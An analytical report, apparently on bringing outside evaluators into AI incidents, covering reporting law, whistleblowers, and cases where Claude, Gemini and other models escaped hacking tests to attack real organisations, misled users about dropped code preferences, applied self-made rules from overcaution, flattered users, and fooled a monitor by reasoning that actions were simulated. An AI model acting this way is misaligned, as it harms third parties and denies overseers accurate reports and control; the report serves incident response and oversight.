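California's definition is narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. It covers stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe nothing close to this level of harm.

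The remaining category might fit better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify their records, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, which is not obviously a control or a monitor. Lawyers could take a long time to settle this, so a developer with 15 days would do better to report and explain its doubts.

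None of the rules in the table requires a developer to warn the victim. The reports go to the EU's AI Office or national regulators, to California's Office of Emergency Services or another public authority, and to New York's Department of Financial Services. Data-breach laws may require a separate notice if an agent takes personal data. Otherwise, an organisation in Services Australia's position must rely on the developer, or an investigator with permission to speak, to tell it.

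California's law also has a useful rule on redaction. A developer that redacts the safety documents it must publish has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. The rule does not apply to an outside evaluator's report, but a contract could copy it so that someone could check years later whether the redactions were fair.

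### Secrecy agreements and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's AI rules. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. It does not cover an evaluator employed by METR, even one working in the developer's office on a company laptop. That evaluator can still report through the public channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide, but the statute does not expressly cancel their confidentiality agreement.

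The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives outsiders some protection. Under the Act, a company cannot use trade-secret law against an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The wording of this immunity does not mention claims for breach of contract. The immunity also requires a suspected violation, but an AI agent can do something dangerous that no law clearly forbids.

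New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is wider in one respect because it protects some individual contractors as well as employees. It also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But it forbids retaliation by an employer, so an evaluator on another organisation's payroll may not qualify.

European law gives more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers and people who work for a company's suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People who follow its reporting rules are not liable for breaking a secrecy agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal such a breach. A contract cannot waive these rights, but the directive does not override legal privilege. An American evaluator investigating an American company may well fall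 outside the directive, so the contract has to include the exception for warning victims and authorities.

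## Responding when a partner's test caused the harm

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found some that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. All three involved test environments belonging to the security company Irregular.

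Anthropic could decide whom to invite to investigate, but Irregular was involved whether anyone invited it or not.

### How a test reaches real systems

Developers often get hacking tests from partners because realistic targets take skill to build and partners can offer more variety. The partner provides a small network of fictional machines, and the model has to retrieve a flag from one of them. The developer provides the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so everyone else's protection depends on the network boundary.

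In July Anthropic blamed the open internet connection in its tests on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and reported that neither company had known the connection was open. Anthropic did not say what the misunderstanding was. Probably each company thought the other had checked the network boundary. Someone could have caught the open connection before the first run by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment.

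The prompt made the open connection more dangerous. It set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. It also wrongly said there was no internet access, which gave Claude a reason to treat any real system it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

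Anthropic eventually found four incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Took administrator control of another organisation's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and apparently deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
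| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | PyPI removed the package within an hour; the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

### What the companies said about the cause

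In its first account, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic listed checks that either company could have made, such as watching the runs live or reading the network logs, and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that the company had no "current open issues". The first claim agrees with Anthropic's account that Claude got out through a route that had been left open, but it is hardly reassuring that a model could do so without skill. The second claim describes the situation in August, after the harm had happened.

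Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case appears to be separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began on OpenAI's own servers. The developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular.

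Four developers had therefore relied on Irregular, and a fault in its environments could affect all of them. Public accounts don't establish whether the Meta and Google tests had the same fault as Anthropic's. Irregular is best placed to know, though it may have promised not to discuss one customer's tests with another.

### How preparing for METR exposed a fourth incident

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This selection was weak because Anthropic had already been wrong about which environments were closed, and an AI agent had helped choose the runs. The search missed the January incident, which staff came across in August while collecting records for METR.

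Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It correctly concluded that the task was now impossible and tried to quit eight times, but an error in Anthropic's harness stopped the quit command from working. Irregular's environment let the model out, but Anthropic's own software had kept it working on the task.

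The model got out by the same route that the internal research model later used. The first three incidents date from April or later, so the route had stayed open for months. If anyone had read the January transcript at the time, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed it before the other attacks, and the victim could have changed its passwords months earlier.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the January incident. They might have found it eventually without METR, but the promise of an outside review gave them a reason to assemble the records again, this time without starting from a list of suspicious runs. A developer can get some of this benefit on the first day by preparing its files as if an investigator were about to ask for all of them.

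Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This search is much better, but finding four known incidents is weak evidence that it would find a fifth. A search that missed three in ten such incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), if each had the same chance of being missed. Claude can also be misled by the material it reviews. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

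### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic concluded that its Claude model Mythos 5 had attacked real systems by mistake, largely because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. By 31 August, the company was describing the incidents as a failure of alignment as well as security. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

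In the meantime, staff had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It was able to recognise the evidence, but seems to have explained it away once it had a plan.

The staff also replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have reduced this behavior more.

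With one change, the staff did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. They inserted a line saying outright that the server was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This partly supports Anthropic's first explanation, because a truthful prompt might have prevented the attack.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business had existed for years barely changed this. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of those interactions were read-only. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearly stating the scope would probably have helped this model more than telling it the truth about the network.

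Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When staff replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the good behaviour described in July's account may have been luck.

The revised explanation affects who has to repair what, because Irregular could close the network but only Anthropic could change the model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included tasks that rewarded only accepting failure and stopping. It released the other version, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now says leaving out that training was a mistake. Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, but this decision probably contributed. Irregular could not have learned about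 the decision by investigating its own servers.

The new account is more believable than the first because it is more embarrassing to Anthropic, which wrote it. But it still rests on the company's own experiments, and AI models graded many of the results. An outsider could also describe some of the same behaviour less harshly. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said the model in the January incident was "fundamentally confused about what is happening". The replays suggest that each model was both confused and reckless, to differing degrees.

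METR's investigation should help settle this. If it began when Anthropic announced it and was not extended, it would have ended in early November. In late November, METR's *Updates* (2026) listed no report on the incidents, but it also omitted METR's OpenAI investigation, so the lack of a listing proves little.

### When the evaluator discloses its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the connection in the tests where Mythos 5 went beyond its task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what followed as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

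The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the last day AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and began an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. It declared an incident, ended the tests and started quarantining what was left of them. On 4 August it announced that it had run the exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of the runs, or about 8%, with 19 separate actions across those 10.

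Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those totals alone cannot show which model was more likely to misbehave, since that also depends on how many runs each had. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

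AISI published its report within a week of noticing the transfers. The report names five factors that may have contributed to the incident, including some of AISI's own choices. Out-Law notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI also acknowledged that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

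AISI's disclosure is a good example of how an evaluator should report its own failure, but AISI counted and classified the actions itself, and another reader might define "unsanctioned" differently. Anthropic plans to study the Mythos 5 transcripts, which will give a second opinion on the model's behaviour. Anthropic is not an obvious choice to judge AISI's precautions, because it has an interest in how much of the blame falls on its model.

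### Stopping every test that shares the model or the environment

AISI's runs began on a Saturday, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests and one day after it identified three break-ins. One of the models responsible was Mythos 5, which AISI was about to run on the live internet without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's posts from July and August do not mention warning AISI that week. A warning might have persuaded AISI to postpone.

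Anthropic told Irregular on Monday 27 July, the same day it contacted the victims. That was reasonably quick, but a partner may be using the same environment for other developers. Anthropic should have told Irregular on Friday, even if it could only say that Claude might have reached the internet.

The developer should stop its own runs and call every other organisation that is testing the model without safeguards to ask them to pause. The partner should pause every test that uses the suspect environment, including tests for rival developers. It can tell those developers that the environment's boundary may be open without revealing whose model got through it.

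### Preserving both sides' records

An investigator needs both the transcripts and the test network's records. Anthropic had the transcripts, but the operator of a test network usually has the network logs, the settings, and a record of who changed them and when.

The partner should save a copy of the faulty settings, then close the opening immediately. Without that copy, nobody may be able to establish how long the network was open or which company opened it. Both companies should give copies of their records to a third party, such as a forensic responder, before the lawyers start arguing over fault.

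The victims' records matter too. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the attack. In *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), EDRM asks companies whether their stored logs could reconstruct such an intrusion, and whether those logs would still exist when needed. The organisation that Claude attacked in January did not hear about it for at least six months and may have routinely deleted its logs by then.

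### Giving one party the job of warning victims

If two companies share an incident, each may assume that the other has called the victim. The same kind of assumption could have left the network open in the first place. One company should be responsible for the call from the start, and the other should make it if the first hasn't done so by an agreed time.

Whoever holds the transcripts should usually notify the affected organisations, since the transcripts show which systems the model entered and what it took. Anthropic did this for its own incidents. It notified three organisations three days after finding the break-ins, although it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

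The warning should leave out whose fault it was, because the victim could wait a long time for the developer and its partner to agree on the cause. Each may hope that the other will have to pay. EDRM advises customers to ask how contracts divide responsibility, liability and indemnity, and those clauses can settle who pays after the victim has been warned. The victim may also file a criminal complaint. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must then investigate, but he overstates this for countries such as the United States, where prosecutors have a good deal of discretion.

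### Keeping the partner as a witness

Anthropic conducted its July review together with Irregular, which was also running its own investigation. This made sense for a week-long review because Irregular knew how its environments were supposed to behave, and excluding it would have slowed the work.

The two companies had reasons not to blame each other. Irregular depends on developers for business, and Anthropic needs somebody to build its tests. In July, they both explained the incident as an honest misunderstanding about a network. That explanation was convenient because it kept blame away from Claude by pointing to the setup, and away from Irregular by calling the problem a misunderstanding. This doesn't mean that either company was dishonest. Anthropic itself later rejected much of the explanation, after staff had spent longer with the evidence.

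An independent evaluator should draw the conclusions and treat the partner as a witness. It should interview the people who configured the environment and compare their answers with the saved settings and the developer's messages. Anthropic's announcement of its METR agreement does not mention access to Irregular's records or employees. Unless Irregular cooperates separately, METR might be able to explain why Claude attacked real companies but not how it was able to reach them.

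METR also runs its own agent tests, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic now says that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The overlap with METR's own work is small and doesn't disqualify METR, but METR's report should mention it.

By 31 August Anthropic had allowed outside cybersecurity tests to resume under new rules. Partners must confirm before every evaluation that the network is closed, check that the task can be solved, watch the runs live, and let the model try to break out under close supervision. These rules are sensible, but the partner still inspects its own environment. After an incident like this one, the developer or another security firm should also test the connection before anyone loads a model without safeguards.

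## Testing a product that is failing in public

When a public chatbot goes wrong, anyone with an account can start testing it the same day and publish the results without showing them to the company first. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, outsiders needed OpenAI's permission to read any of the transcripts.

### What a tester can learn from an ordinary account

A tester first tries to reproduce the fault by starting a new conversation and repeating the prompt that caused it, recording the exact wording, time, account type and country. Chatbots vary their answers, so one failure shows only that the product can fail. If the prompt fails in 10 of 200 attempts, its true failure rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Even with no failures in 200 attempts, it could still fail once in every 100, which would be serious in a product with millions of users.

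Testers can change one detail at a time, such as the age the user gives, to look for the groups most affected. They can check a claimed repair by rerunning the old prompts along with reworded versions, since the company may have blocked only the wording that appeared in the news.

External evaluators usually cannot tell whether the developer changed the product between two tests. The developer can replace the model, edit its hidden instructions or adjust a filter without telling anyone. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 14 April 2026) reported complaints from some of Claude's heaviest users that its performance had declined. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then admitted to a series of engineering missteps in its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind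 Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Users had noticed a real decline, but only Anthropic could find the cause.

Outsiders also lack the company's logs and rarely know how many people use a feature, so they usually can't tell whether a 5% failure rate means fifty people harmed or fifty thousand. A tester who always opens a new conversation may miss a fault that appears only after weeks of talking with the same user.

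### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The results of those tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

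The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like flattery, so users' approval probably helped to hide the fault. Their approval had probably also helped to cause it, because OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy back.

Users complained publicly over the weekend, and Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April. OpenAI says it was also watching early use and internal signals. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous model the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

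OpenAI named no outside body that verified the rollback. The programmer Simon Willison compared ChatGPT's old and new hidden instructions, which other people had extracted, and the new ones included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". The comparison confirmed the first repair but could not show which model was running. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested the restored product for *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He got strange results, and in some cases the model disagreed with users' preferences almost regardless of what they were. Outsiders could not say how much the product had improved because they could not test the withdrawn version alongside it.

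An outside evaluator might have caught the sycophancy before release. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already described tests for it, so somebody with a day's early access could probably have measured the change. OpenAI might not have acted on the result, though, since it had gone ahead with the release despite its own testers' unease.

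### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, which they could not have done with ChatGPT's private conversations.

AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, published an early count. In January, the New York Times (2026) published a larger one in *Musk's Chatbot Flooded X With Millions of Sexualized Images in Days*, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*.

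| Who counted | Period | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 collected | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | Nine days | 4.4 million posted | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised; about 23,000 of these showed children |

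The last two estimates differ partly because the campaign group also counted images of men and children. It used an AI model to identify sexualised images, and its staff checked by hand the ones that seemed to show children. Its figure of 23,000 is based on 101 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group didn't examine the prompts, so it could not say how many of the three million images showed real people who had not consented. Still, all three counts found very large numbers of sexualised images, despite using different methods.

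On 9 January X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports a test of xAI's fix. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing between the two rounds.

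Grok's public account was meanwhile producing fewer of these images, but the chatbot was still making them in private. Anyone who counted only public posts would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. Reuters could not count the private images, and only xAI knew how many people had asked for them. The reporters' method is still a good one for a retest, because everyone in the photographs was an adult who had agreed to the test.

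### The claims that Claude sabotaged code

In late November 2026, several customers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* traces the dispute to a 24 November post in which Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude tried to sabotage AI research at several stages.

The customers had reason to be suspicious. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited the model's help with building advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement listed only the safeguards users could see, while the hidden ones appeared in the model's system card, a long technical document. The hidden safeguards could alter a user's prompt or steer the model's internal calculations. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert,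 an AI researcher, who called the policy "appalling". Anthropic dropped it on 10 June after researchers protested, as Willison also noted.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits had affected about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing the limits (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). They could have focused their requests on language-model research, but only if they already suspected something.

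The most detailed accusation in November came from Jake Kozloski, the head of Keeper, an AI matchmaking company. He published a timeline and four redacted exhibits, including the deployed code, which lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. Freedom Bunker's repost of an article by the finance blog ZeroHedge gives the fullest account of this evidence. By Kozloski's account, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed, but within two hours its helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and added skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, one of its agents deleted them. In November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included.

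Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the blue eyes too. Kozloski also claimed that Claude had sabotaged a model that estimates IQ, but Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he had not released the logs for that claim.

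If the exhibits are genuine, Claude broke an instruction and misled its users about it. The exhibits don't show that it meant to do harm or that Anthropic had trained it to. Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that its fix "drops those preferences", and the summary with the code mentioned the change in one line. Kozloski conceded that no human had read every line.

The other evidence is weaker. Kozloski had asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and another customer told the same model to find Claude's "nonsense". Such prompts make a model more likely to find what the user already suspects. An artist known as Astropulse posted a comparison in which an image model built with Neon's help did far better than one built with Claude's. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work.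 Some customers got Claude to confess, but Drew Breunig, the founder of an AI company, argued that isolated screenshots and conversations cannot prove intent to sabotage.

Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. This explanation fits the Keeper timeline well, since later agents treated one agent's label as a rule. It explains less well why Claude told the lead that every preference was included.

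Anthropic's own tests give the complaints some support. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Claude Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report. It also left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. But giving up early is different from secretly changing a customer's code, and Keeper's exhibits are about a different model.

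Press accounts up to 28 November name no independent evaluator that had received the customers' records. Kozloski invited two people to check his logs and offered to show them to independent researchers over a live screen share. One of the two, a commentator who writes as Crémieux, pointed out that Claude had warned the engineer. This check was useful, but a screen share lets the accuser choose what to show. Anthropic asked customers for session IDs to look up what had happened, which would leave the company investigating itself. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur, asked Anthropic to publish third-party audits instead.

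The UK AI Security Institute had already tested whether Claude would sabotage research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, describes how the institute placed four earlier Claude models in constructed settings as research agents inside an AI company. The tests did not include Opus 5.5 or any customer's code, so they cannot settle what happened at Keeper.

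An evaluator could test Keeper's claim without access to Anthropic's systems. Keeper would supply its code as it stood on 20 October, with the original instructions and no members' data. The evaluator would run the task 50 times with Opus 5.5 and 50 times with a rival model, then repeat both with hair colour in place of skin tone. Reviewers who did not know which model had written the code would check it for missing preferences. If Opus 5.5 dropped skin tone often and hair colour almost never, it would probably be applying a rule about sensitive traits.

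Evaluators need a different comparison for the claims about AI research, because Anthropic openly trained Fable 5.2 to be weaker at some of that work, such as improving the design of language models. A poor result there would not be evidence of hidden sabotage. They would have to look instead for cases where Claude misreported what it had done.

### What the law allows a tester to do

Companies' terms of service often forbid trying to bypass safeguards or collect outputs automatically. The usual penalty is an account ban, which can end a study halfway through. Testers can keep records outside the account and ask a colleague to repeat key results, but opening new accounts to evade a ban weakens their legal position.

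A company can also sue researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had gathered posts for earlier research. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The group still counted Grok's images two years later, but a researcher without lawyers might not have risked doing the same.

Asking a public chatbot an awkward question is probably not hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited part of the main US computer-misuse law to people who enter areas of a system that are closed to them. A tester who uses a leaked password, or uses a chatbot to get into the company's servers, faces much more legal risk. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The UK's Computer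 Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research.

The limits on testing are much stricter for child abuse imagery. In the UK and the US, a person who gets a model to produce such an image may be committing a serious crime, and intending to test the safeguards is not a general defence. US law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it does not cover making them. A tester who suspects a product of producing this material should stop and report it to the police or an authorised hotline. They should not try to reproduce it or send anyone the image as proof.

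Authorised bodies can look for images that others have already made. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The images were strong evidence of harm, but the users' claims could not prove that Grok had made them.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The legal protection for this testing depends on regulations and covers only the bodies that ministers authorise. A developer that wants outside help with such tests during an incident therefore needs to know beforehand which organisations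 are authorised.

### Safe harbours, flaw reports and bug bounties

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. During an incident, the promise not to suspend accounts may matter more, because testing whether the safeguards work looks much like trying to defeat them.

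A company could publish such a promise within hours. It could name the fault it wants people to test, require them to use their own photographs or those of consenting adults, and tell them to stop if an outside system is at risk. But a company cannot give anyone permission to break criminal law or invade another person's privacy. A safe harbour also doesn't give testers any logs. It would have protected the Reuters reporters' accounts, but it would not have shown them what xAI had changed between their two rounds of tests.

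Flaw reports give the company something it can check. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for AI flaws and a central body to pass reports to every developer that may be affected. A good report during an incident would include the prompt, the output, the time, the product version if the tester knows it, and how often the fault appeared. For a complaint like Keeper's, it should also include the session ID and the state of the code before Claude changed it. The customer should keep a full copy so an evaluator can later compare it with the company's version.

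Reporting a fault privately first makes sense if publication would help attackers, but less so when the fault is already harming users and they need to know how to avoid it. In that case, a tester could publish a warning immediately and leave out the exact prompts until the company has fixed the product.

Bug bounties pay people only for finding the kinds of fault that the company has listed. When OpenAI opened its general bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say, so a report about flattery would have earned nothing. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's safeguards on biology, but it chose who took part and made them sign a secrecy agreement. Such a programme can find dangerous weaknesses without publicising them, but it is a poor way to inform the public during an incident because the participants have agreed not to talk.

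A temporary bounty would be more useful once the company says it has fixed the product. The company could pay people who find the first few cases where the old fault returns, and let them publish the failure rate after a few days. In Grok's case, testers using photographs of themselves could have shown xAI on the first day that its fix was incomplete.

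## What cybersecurity and accident investigations show

AI developers could copy either of two long-established ways of bringing outsiders into an emergency, though both have known faults. A company that discovers a data breach usually calls a lawyer and a forensic firm. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, a federal agency takes over the investigation, and the manufacturer can take part only on the agency's terms.

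### Paying for help in advance

An incident-response retainer is a contract that a company signs with a forensic firm before anything goes wrong. The company typically buys a block of hours. The contract sets the fees, how soon the firm must call back or send somebody, and which tools it may run on the company's machines. If a breach happens, the firm can start work without negotiating terms first.

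Capital One had the security firm Mandiant on retainer from November 2015, partly so that the bank could respond quickly to an incident, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). For 2019, the bank had paid in advance for 285 hours (ArentFox Schiff, *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*), which is about one week's work for a team of seven.

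There is little good independent evidence that such a contract saves time and money, though it seems obvious that it does. The best-known figures come from an annual survey that IBM publishes and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million in the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). In ITPro's *Mega data breaches cost megabucks, says IBM*, the institute's founder, Larry Ponemon, said that proper planning for incident response can "significantly reduce these costs". The 2022 edition put the saving from having a response team and regularly testing its plan at $2.66 million. The 2023 edition put the saving from a high level of planning and testing at $1.49 million.

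Those savings come from comparing well-prepared companies with badly prepared ones, which differ in many other ways. A company that can afford a retainer probably also keeps better logs and employs more security staff. In 2026 IBM credited extensive use of AI and automation in security with saving $1.93 million. But IBM also weighed 30 factors, and the largest saving was $253,805, from building security checks into software development, according to *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means*, a blog post by the security vendor Cycode. AI and automation were also on that list, so the same tools appear to save either nearly $2 million or less than $254,000, depending on the comparison. If response planning was on the list at all, its estimated saving was no more than about 5% of the average cost of a breach.

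The survey also leaves out every company whose preparation prevented a breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that the survey draws on interviews tied to 602 breached organisations, and that security teams quietly use it to justify their budgets. IBM itself sells incident-response services. These limitations don't make the numbers false, but they do make them a poor basis for a developer to estimate a retainer's value.

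Forensic investigators give a practical reason to hire a firm before a breach. In interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), they said that a firm hired afterwards has to learn the client's network while also trying to find the intruder. Drafting the contract can also delay the start. The investigators sell this service, so they are not neutral, but it would be surprising if they were wrong about the delay. But some lawyers preferred a new firm because the existing one might play down its own failure to prevent the breach.

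### Why companies hire experts through lawyers

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If customers sue a company, their lawyers would want any candid forensic report on what it did wrong. Two rules may allow the company to withhold the report.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an outside expert who helps the lawyer understand the client's affairs. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia gives the classic example of an accountant who, like a translator, makes a client's finances understandable to the lawyer. The privilege does not apply if the client really wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

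Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent who badly needs the material and can't get it elsewhere may overcome it. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can usually obtain server logs.

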